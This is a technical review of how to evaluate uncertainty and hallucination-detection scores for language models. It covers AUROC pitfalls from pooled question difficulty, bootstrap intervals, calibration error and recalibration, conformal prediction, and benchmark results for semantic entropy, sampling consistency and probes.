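Very weak models cause the same problem because they give too few right answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two models with 3 billion weights on 200 trivia questions, of which one model answered 12 correctly and the other 5. The 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. On the first model, a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.836 and semantic entropy scored 0.691. On the second, word overlap scored 0.873 and semantic entropy 0.892. The paper describes the simple measure as statistically tied with the methods that check samples for consistency, but with intervals this wide, a tie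 is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

### Easy and hard questions in one pool

A score can have a high AUROC merely because it separates easy questions from hard ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have a confidence of 1. Only one answer to the second is right, and all ten have a confidence of 0. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, because all ten answers have the same confidence.

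Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into its two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so the sum is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. Most tests of uncertainty scores label one answer per question. λ is then zero, so the AUROC does not measure how well the score separates right and wrong answers to the same question.

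A score can have a high AUROC just by tracking how hard each problem is. Bulut took 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems by the model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt. The score used no information about the solution itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873. In another test, a small classifier was used to predict whether each solution was right from a model's internal values after the first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions to compare.

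A system that decides which questions to pass to a person only needs to recognise the questions the model is likely to get wrong. Semantic entropy and predictive variance can help with this, but they can't rank answers to the same question, because they give each question a single value and so have a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. Choosing between two answers to the same question requires a score that differs between them. Even a score that separates right answers from wrong ones well may not improve a vote among the samples.

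Pooling data sets has a similar effect. If one set is easier than another, any score that runs higher on the easy set gets a higher AUROC. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the order of two methods, and links this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The simplest remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for each data set. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also groups answers by difficulty, computes AUROC within each group and weights the groups by their number of right–wrong pairs. This reduced its method's lead over the model's stated confidence from 0.08 to 0.05, so part of the lead had come from recognising hard questions.

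### Resampling questions to get an interval

A test uses one set of questions out of many that it could have used, and its confidence interval should reflect that choice. The usual method is the bootstrap:

1. From the N questions in the test, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers, scores and labels that belong to each drawn question together.
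3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

Wang points out that sampling new answers to the same questions measures the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. A model that always gave the same answers would show no variation between runs, yet its accuracy could still differ by several points on a different set of a hundred questions.

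Treating answers as independent also makes confidence intervals too narrow when several answers share a question. Bulut resampled by question and found an interval from 0.870 to 0.876 for the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, which covered 91,573 problems. For a second data set, with 16,384 answers to only 64 questions, the interval was about ten times as wide, from 0.875 to 0.938.

To compare two scores, an evaluator should compute both AUROCs on each resampled set and take the interval of their difference. Hard questions then affect both AUROCs, so their effect partly cancels out in the difference. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is more likely to miss a real difference. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) used paired differences to compare uncertainty scores with a count of the tokens in each answer. It resampled prompts as if they were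 independent, even if they drew on the same source document, so its intervals may be too narrow.

If errors are very rare, some resampled sets contain none, so their AUROC is undefined. With the eight answers, this would happen about 2% of the time.

### Trivial baselines

An AUROC of 0.75 is worth little if a word count gets 0.74. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a smaller gap between semantic entropy and the average length of the sampled answers on Mistral than on Llama. On Mistral, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.732 and average length had 0.713. The standard deviation of the lengths had a higher AUROC than their average on Llama, at 0.751, but only 0.610 on Mistral.

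One way to remove the effect of length is to compare hallucinated and sound answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) sorted answers into bins by length and balanced the two groups within each bin. Length alone then had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. Matching also removes any real tendency for longer answers to be wrong, so a designer should look at the figures both with and without matching.

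The probability of the whole answer is another baseline that needs only one run. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues criticize many studies for leaving it out. In their tests on two models, it had a PRR of 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. On outputs of more than 210 characters, its PRR was 0.26, compared with 0.44 for semantic entropy. The extra computation for sampling was therefore worthwhile on long outputs but not on the shortest ones.

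A baseline can also use no information from the answer. Bulut predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem from the problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text and the identity of the model. On a small set of held-out problems, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the early part of the model's reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17.

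## Measuring whether the score can be read as a probability

A confidence score is calibrated if the answers that get a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level:

P(right | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is independent of discrimination. Five of the eight answers in the earlier table are right, so a score that gave all eight a confidence of 0.625 would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, making it useless for deciding which answers to check. A score of 0.51 for every right answer and 0.49 for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but anyone who read it as a probability would think every answer had about an even chance of being right.

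A good ranking is enough to send the most doubtful answers to a reviewer. Calibration matters when a user sees the score, or when a program compares it with a threshold derived from costs, such as the 75% in the earlier example.

### From disagreement to a probability

Variance and entropy are not probabilities that an answer is right. The result of subtracting an entropy from 1 depends on the entropy's unit, as it did with BALD. The chance that two samples differ lies between 0 and 1, but subtracting it from 1 doesn't necessarily give the probability that a particular answer is right. For the ten answers about Australia, the subtraction gives 0.46, while Canberra's agreement rate is 0.6, and at most one of these can be the probability that Canberra is right. Converting such scores into probabilities requires a mapping fitted to labelled answers.

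The agreement rate looks more like a probability, but its minimum is above zero. On a four-option question, the most common answer always has at least a quarter of the samples, so the rate cannot represent a confidence below 0.25. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that the minimum is far lower on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The same rate can therefore mean different things on the two kinds of question.

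The agreement rate overstates accuracy more when there are fewer samples. A model that picks among four options at random is right 25% of the time, but its average agreement rate is 42% with ten samples and about 32% with fifty, because one option usually comes up more often than the others by chance.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so the usual measures first sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. They then compare each group's accuracy with its mean confidence:

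ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Maximum calibration error (MCE) = the largest |accuracy − mean confidence| in any group

The Brier score needs no groups. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = average of (confidence − y)²

Splitting the eight answers at an agreement rate of 0.75 makes two groups of four. The upper group has a mean confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.175. The lower group has a mean of 0.525 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.025. The ECE is ½ × 0.175 + ½ × 0.025 = 0.10, and the MCE is 0.175. The Brier score is

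(0 + 1 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 8 = 0.23

More than half of this comes from the wrong answer with an agreement rate of 1.0.

| Confidence given to the eight answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| Agreement rate squared | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.266 |
| 0.625 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 (one group) | 0.234 |

Squaring the rates leaves the ranking alone and, with the same two groups of four, makes the calibration worse. The constant score gives all eight answers the same confidence, so they form a single group in which confidence and accuracy are both 0.625. Its ECE is the best of the three, which is why an ECE should never appear without a measure of discrimination beside it. The Brier score reflects both properties. For a perfectly calibrated score and a model with accuracy a, it equals

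a(1 − a) − variance of the confidences

so a calibrated score beats the constant guess only to the extent that it gives different answers different confidences. On the eight answers, the agreement rate barely beats it.

### Reliability diagrams and the choice of groups

A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its mean confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal represents an overconfident group, whose mean confidence is higher than its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits the diagram to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) and uses it because it shows calibration across the whole range of confidence, which a single number cannot do. The eight answers give two points, both below the diagonal.

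Their ECE depends heavily on the grouping:

| Groups | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| All eight answers together | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Split at 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Split at 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| One group for each distinct score | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Large groups hide errors that cancel out. In the upper group of four, the confident wrong answer makes the mean confidence too high, while the right answers at 0.8 and 0.9 have the opposite effect. Small groups exaggerate the error, since a group with one answer has an accuracy of either 0 or 1 and almost always shows a gap. Even a perfectly calibrated score has an ECE above zero on a finite test. With 400 questions in ten groups of 40 and confidences around 0.7, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.06.

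If a score is overconfident at every level, the number of groups hardly affects its ECE, because there is no underconfidence to cancel the overconfidence within a group. Ma and colleagues recomputed their calibration errors with 10, 20 and 30 groups. The average token probability of Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the harder set of arithmetic problems, had an ECE of 0.457 each time. The MCE was much less stable, and for Qwen3-8B-Thinking on the 300 SVAMP problems it rose from 0.017 with 10 groups to 0.858 with 30. A single wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.86, alone in its group, would be enough to cause this. An MCE is therefore worth reporting only if every group is reasonably large.

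### Low calibration error on easy questions

A score that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to the model's error rate, so it can look well calibrated on easy questions. Ma and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens from Qwen3-8B-Thinking and found an ECE of 0.042 on GSM8K, where the model was right 95.8% of the time, and 0.190 on GSMHard, where it was right 81.0% of the time. Both ECEs equal the error rate, and so do the Brier scores, so the confidence was practically 1 for every answer and equally uninformative on both sets.

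As in the dropout test, a low ECE can mean only that the average confidence happens to be near the accuracy. Ding tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions and compared the agreement rate, the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its answer being true. The ECEs of these three confidence scores were between 0.30 and 0.39. Averaging their ranks lowered the ECE to 0.13, but the combined score tracked correctness no better than the agreement rate alone. If the ranks ran evenly from 0 to 1, their average would be 0.5 for any model, and this model answered about half of the GPQA questions correctly in the main experiment. The ECE may therefore have fallen only because the average rank happened to be close to the model's accuracy.

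A simple check is to compare the Brier score with the constant guess's a(1 − a).

### How well calibrated the raw scores are

Researchers noticed poor calibration in neural networks well before large language models were common. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks made fewer classification errors than older ones but were less well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why agreement rates match accuracy when base models give short answers but not when they reason first. They suggest that the model has to be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to reach each answer, because otherwise training could not have adjusted those probabilities from the first token. Such prediction is plausible for a one-word reply, but less so when the answer depends on a page of working that the model has not written yet.

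Most people use models that have had further training, such as instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

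Written reasoning can improve calibration. In Ding's experiment, students on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from models in the gpt-4.1 family. When gpt-4.1-mini reasoned before answering GPQA questions, its ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Its average agreement rate barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, while the accuracy of its most common answer rose from 52% to 58%, so most of the improvement came from better answers. An ECE of 0.22 is still far too high to treat the agreement rate as a probability.

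Newer models are also overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images. All eight had higher average confidence than accuracy. The gap was 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, and as much as 59.6 points for others.

### Recalibration with labelled answers

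Recalibration fits a mapping from scores to probabilities on one set of labelled answers and applies it to new ones. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, a and b:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The score s can be any score, including an entropy, for which a will be negative. If the score is already a probability p, s is usually its log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides the log-odds by one number and omits b. For example, dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.75, because odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. An agreement rate of 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so a designer has to cap the rate below 1 first or use the plain rate as s.

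Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the rising step function that fits the labels best, by merging neighbouring scores whenever a higher score has a lower accuracy. On the eight answers it gives three steps:

| Agreement rate | Right answers | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

The ECE on these eight answers is now exactly zero, which proves nothing, because the mapping used their labels.

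Neither method can fix a bad ranking. Platt scaling leaves the order of the answers, and so the AUROC, unchanged unless a is negative, in which case it reverses the order. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, but it never moves an answer above one that had a higher score. The wrong answer that scored 1.0 still gets the highest confidence, which is now 0.8. If a score does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, the best mapping gives every answer the model's average accuracy.

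Besides their dropout test, Ma and colleagues applied isotonic regression and Platt scaling to token probabilities from a single run, using temperature scaling as the form of Platt scaling for answer tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.091. About 50 labelled examples were enough for a large improvement. GSMHard needed fewer examples than the easier datasets because a random sample from it contains more errors. Fifty of this model's answers would include about 9 wrong ones on GSM8K and more than 30 on GSMHard.

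The researchers suggest choosing extra wrong answers for the calibration set when labels are scarce. The fit would then have to give those answers less weight, or the mapping would underestimate accuracy.

The gains in ECE are weak evidence that the score distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GSMHard, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.298 to 0.077, but the Brier score afterwards was 0.217. Assigning every answer the same probability, equal to the model's accuracy, would have given a better Brier score of 0.210.

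### Using a mapping on other questions or models

Ma and colleagues also fitted mappings for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one set of questions and applied them unchanged elsewhere.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
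| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

Mappings from GSM8K, the easier set, improved calibration on GSMHard, but mappings from GSMHard made calibration on GSM8K worse in three of four cases. Llama answered 82% of GSM8K questions correctly and 35% of GSMHard questions, so a mapping from GSMHard lowers confidence far too much for GSM8K. A mapping from GSM8K lowers confidence too little for GSMHard, but the raw scores there were so overconfident that any reduction helped. Calibration on GSMHard was still very poor after the mapping, with an ECE of 0.413.

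A fitted mapping depends heavily on the model's accuracy on the questions used to fit it. Ma and colleagues asked Llama whether its answers were true and applied Platt scaling to the resulting confidence. The slope a was similar for the two question sets, 0.53 for GSM8K and 0.57 for GSMHard, but the intercept b was 0.48 for GSM8K and −1.74 for GSMHard. As a result, a raw confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.84 with the GSM8K mapping and 0.38 with the GSMHard mapping.

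A calibration mapping fitted on one model can fail completely on another. With Qwen's isotonic mapping from GSM8K, Llama's ECE on the same questions was 0.624 and its Brier score was 0.534, the values a constant confidence of 0.20 would produce. Qwen's raw scores were nearly all close to 1, so Llama's scores, which were lower, probably all mapped to the lowest value. With temperature scaling, the ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, so nearly every answer must have had a confidence near zero. The drop in ECE from 0.622 to 0.304 on GSMHard looks like the same failure. Very low confidence raises the ECE less when most answers are wrong.

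A designer should therefore refit the mapping for each model and type of question, and whenever the model version, prompt or sampling temperature changes.

### Auditing with an uncalibrated score

Scores can help measure a model's accuracy without being recalibrated. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions into groups by stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy even if the stated confidence is poorly calibrated, because it is used only to group the answers.

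With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when the number of checks in each group was proportional to its size, and 4.56 points when every group got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence reduced the error a little with proportional checks but increased it with equal numbers.

### Conformal prediction

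Conformal prediction gives up on a probability for each answer. It returns a set of answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, builds the sets from sampled answers alone:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and collect n calibration questions with known answers.
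2. Sample K answers to each question, group them by meaning and rank the groups by frequency.
3. Record the rank of the right answer, or infinity if it never appeared.
4. Sort the n ranks from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it M.
5. For a new question, return the M most common answers.

With 99 calibration questions and an α of 0.1, the position is 90. If the right answer ranked first on 82 questions, second on 9, third on 3 and never appeared on 5, the 90th rank is 2. The system would then return two answers, Canberra and Sydney, to the question about Australia.

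The proof assumes only that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new question's rank is then equally likely to be any of the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being 90 or less. The argument holds even for a strongly biased model, because a worse model gets a larger M.

The guarantee covers an average over questions like those in the calibration set. If easy and hard questions are equally common, sets that contain the right answer for 99% of easy questions and 81% of hard ones meet a 90% target. A user with a hard question then has an 81% chance, rather than 90%, of getting a set that contains the right answer. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With any one sample of 99 questions, the true rate would typically differ from 90% by about three points for a score without ties. Exchangeability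 fails if someone picked the calibration questions for their difficulty, or if the model changes after calibration.

Mouzouni tested the method on GPT-4.1 with ten samples per question and a target of 90%.

| Task | Sets containing a right answer | Questions with no right answer in 20 samples | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 97.6% | 0.5% | 1.00 |
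| GSM8K, arithmetic | 95.6% | 2.4% | 1.00 |
| MMLU, four-option questions | 83.8% | 15.2% | 1.11 |
| BigBench, film recommendations | 79.2% | 20.8% | 1.10 |
| HumanEval, programming | 70.7% | 26.8% | 1.32 |

Three of the five tasks missed the target. In each, more than 10% of the questions had no right answer among the model's samples, so M should have been infinite, meaning that no set of sampled answers is large enough. The experiment used a finite M anyway, so the guarantee no longer applied. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to the model's limited ability and reports that, when the samples included a right answer, the sets contained one for at least 96% of the questions. But nobody can identify those questions in advance. A simple fix for multiple-choice questions is to rank the options that never appeared after those that did, so that a set can grow to include every option.

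There are other reasons to be cautious about the experiment. For TruthfulQA and HumanEval, the program grouped the samples by whether a judge model or unit tests had marked them right or wrong, and a system answering new questions may not have that information. The paper also gives two figures for MMLU under the same settings, 83.8% in the main results and 98.0% in a comparison of scoring rules, without explaining the difference.

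## Where disagreement between samples does flag errors

Disagreement between samples is most useful for short factual questions with open-ended answers. On trivia questions, one such score had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.92 in OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The same score was much weaker on multiple-choice questions, summaries and code, where a score that needs only a single run often did as well or better.

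### The 2024 *Nature* study

The best-known evidence is the test of semantic entropy that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search queries and arithmetic word problems. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, which the researchers withheld because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study.

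With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, ranging from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. Another method, P(True), puts the model's sampled answers in a prompt and uses the probability the model assigns to the main answer being true. It reached 0.70, even with up to 20 solved examples in the prompt. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts errors from the network's internal values, reached 0.69, and scored lower when its training questions came from a different set.

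Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary and change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named the mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D. Misconceptions learned from training text and reasoning flaws that recur in every run do not count as confabulations.

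The correctness labels in the test did not separate confabulations from consistent errors. Semantic entropy therefore lost points for missing consistent errors, and the researchers describe their figures as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations make up a large part of all errors, because the probe could in principle catch other kinds of error and still did worse than semantic entropy. This inference is weak because the probe was a simple classifier with 400 training examples per question set, and better probes have since beaten sampling.

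On the 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True), and also did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But once the researchers had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

### Differences between tasks

OpenHalDet covers 17 data sets, with labels from GPT-4o mini. A version of SelfCheckGPT had a high AUROC on trivia. It splits an answer into sentences, uses an entailment model to measure how strongly the other samples contradict each one, and scores the answer by its most contradicted sentence.

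| AUROC of SelfCheckGPT | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice science | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| XSum, one-sentence summaries | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| HumanEval, programming | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The poor results on code probably come more from how the samples were compared than from the samples themselves. An entailment model trained on ordinary sentences can't reliably detect whether two programs do the same thing. A cruder score that measured only shared words did better on three of the four models, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.73.

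Vashurin and colleagues' LM-Polygraph benchmark shows a similar pattern with a different metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The table compares the probability of the answer, which takes one run to compute, with the average dissimilarity between all pairs of samples, as judged by an entailment model. Each cell gives the figure for Stable LM 2 12B first, then the one for Mistral 7B.

| Task | PRR, probability of the answer | PRR, dissimilarity of samples |
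|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.67 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.35 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.35, 0.41 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.27, 0.34 |
| XSum, summaries | −0.09, 0.06 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Sampling has a small advantage on open questions and a large one on summaries, where the probability of the text is almost unrelated to its quality. It does clearly worse on multiple choice, and Vashurin and colleagues suggest this is because a model choosing from a few fixed options has little room to produce varied answers. The arithmetic result depends on which sampling score is used, since semantic entropy reached 0.40 and 0.48 on the same problems.

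Sampling looks far better when Vashurin and colleagues combine all their data sets and group the outputs by length. For outputs of 139 to 210 characters, the dissimilarity score had a PRR of 0.78, compared with 0.38 for the probability of the answer. But on the individual summary, translation and arithmetic sets, its PRR never exceeded 0.41. The combined results probably exaggerate how well sampling works on long text, because translations scored above 0.8 on the benchmark's quality measure and summaries below 0.1, so merely telling the two apart would raise the PRR.

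On translation alone, the better method depended on how the benchmark measured quality. The answer's probability did better with COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, and dissimilarity did better with AlignScore, a model that checks whether one text supports another. The dissimilarity score relies on a similar kind of model, so some of its success with AlignScore may come from errors the two models share.

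### Cheaper signals from one answer

Averaged over its 17 data sets, OpenHalDet gives little reason to prefer sampling when token probabilities are available:

| Average AUROC | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, five samples | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
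| Asking whether the answer is correct | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| MIND, a trained probe | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Averaged over many kinds of task, SelfCheckGPT narrowly beat perplexity and self-assessment (asking the model whether its answer was correct) on the smallest Llama model. On the same average, self-assessment beat SelfCheckGPT by eight or nine points on the two Qwen3 models, with one extra call. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT beat perplexity on all four models, by one to eight points.

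On Llama 3.2 3B, scoring up to 100 answers took 4.5 seconds with perplexity, 174 seconds with self-assessment and about 440 seconds with most of the methods that drew five samples.

Semantic entropy's low scores here, including an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55 on GSM8K, conflict with the 0.79 in the *Nature* study. The implementation probably explains much of the gap. In the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single sentence, whereas OpenHalDet told models to solve arithmetic problems step by step and then grouped the complete responses by meaning. Two correct solutions that explain their steps differently may not entail each other, so they can end up in separate groups.

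The benchmark also weights the samples by their probabilities, which can hide disagreement between long texts. Suppose two solutions reach different answers and have log-probabilities of −20 and −25. The first gets over 99% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.04 nats, whereas counting each answer once gives 0.69 nats. Extracting the final answers and counting them avoids both problems.

Asking a model about its own answer has not always worked so well. In LM-Polygraph, P(True) had an average PRR of about zero on question answering for both base models. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to detect gaps in their knowledge. But the models in OpenHalDet are similar in size, so their instruction tuning or more recent training may matter more than size.

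Stated confidence was usually a poor signal, with multiple choice as the main exception. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, the best method of asking the model for its confidence had a PRR of 0.44, compared with 0.32 for the best sampling score. On TriviaQA, sampling did better, with 0.60 compared with 0.55 for stated confidence.

Vashurin and colleagues left out sampling methods when scoring individual claims in a long text, because a newly sampled text may not mention the claim. The best single-run score they found was claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether the other tokens the model considered likely would have changed the claim's meaning. On biographies by a Mistral model, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the claim's tokens. Farquhar and colleagues make sampling possible for individual claims by turning each one into questions, but their method takes many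 more model calls.

Probes had the highest averages on all four models in OpenHalDet and need no extra samples, but they require labelled answers and access to the network's internal values. Li and colleagues trained each probe on 60% of the answers from a data set and tested it on another part of the same set, which is the easiest case for a probe. In the *Nature* study, probes did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, whereas semantic entropy did not depend on training data. Sampling is therefore a better choice for a system that has no labelled answers, or whose users may ask about anything.

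### An on-device model without token probabilities

Some systems expose only text. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited one of these, a model with about 3 billion weights that Apple offers to app developers and that runs on the user's device. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, whether it was right or wrong.

The audit compared disagreement among five samples with four signals from a single response: stated confidence, the balance of hedging and checking phrases in the reasoning, a combination of the two, and length. On TriviaQA, sample disagreement had an AUROC of 0.75, and the best single-response signal had 0.56. On GSM8K, sample disagreement had 0.79, and the best single-response signal, length, had 0.68. Both differences are statistically significant. The comparison omits perplexity, often the strongest low-compute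 signal in the benchmarks, because Apple's interface does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate it.

A reader would have had little chance of spotting the errors unaided. When Pandey and colleagues gave a classifier 15 visible features of the model's confident answers, such as length, readability and hedging, it detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.55.

The AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79 measure how well disagreement predicted errors in a separately generated answer. For errors in the most common sampled answer, the figures rose to 0.77 and 0.87. A system that scores answers by agreement should therefore show the most common answer.

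Pandey and colleagues then made the system withhold an answer when the samples disagreed too much. Accuracy on factual questions rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the system answered only 28.2% of them. The test had 103 questions, so these percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 44 | 59 |
| Shown | 24 | 5 |
| Withheld | 20 | 54 |

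The filter removed 54 of 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of 44 right ones. Only 29 answers were shown, so the 95% interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 65% to 92%.

On 76 questions with a false premise, such as those about something that does not exist, the same approach cut confident invented answers from 57 (75.0%) to 2 (2.6%). Invented answers probably vary a lot because there is no fact behind them. Part of the drop comes from a strict threshold, since the filter also withheld 72% of the answers to ordinary factual questions.

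### Agents that repeat a whole task

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to work through a task in several steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) measured whether agents that behave inconsistently are also wrong more often. The agents answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different documents. They could search for titles, open a document or give a final answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

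Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in each group of ten runs, so two runs could reach the same answer and still count as different. A question was "consistent" if the ten runs followed at most two sequences and "inconsistent" if they followed four or more.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, consistent | Accuracy, inconsistent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
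| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |

The AUROC column uses the best measure for each model, which was the number of action sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the other three. Choosing the best measure on the test questions slightly inflates these figures. In a separate comparison on 100 questions with five runs each, consistency had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.74 for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Combining the two signals did not help.

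Much of the link between consistency and accuracy comes from question difficulty. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between inconsistency and errors was fairly strong for Gemini (0.49), weak for GPT-5 and Llama (0.16 each) and absent for Claude (0.01). The adjustment may go too far, because it defines difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, including the one under study. The adjustment also matters little to someone who only wants to send likely errors to a person for review.

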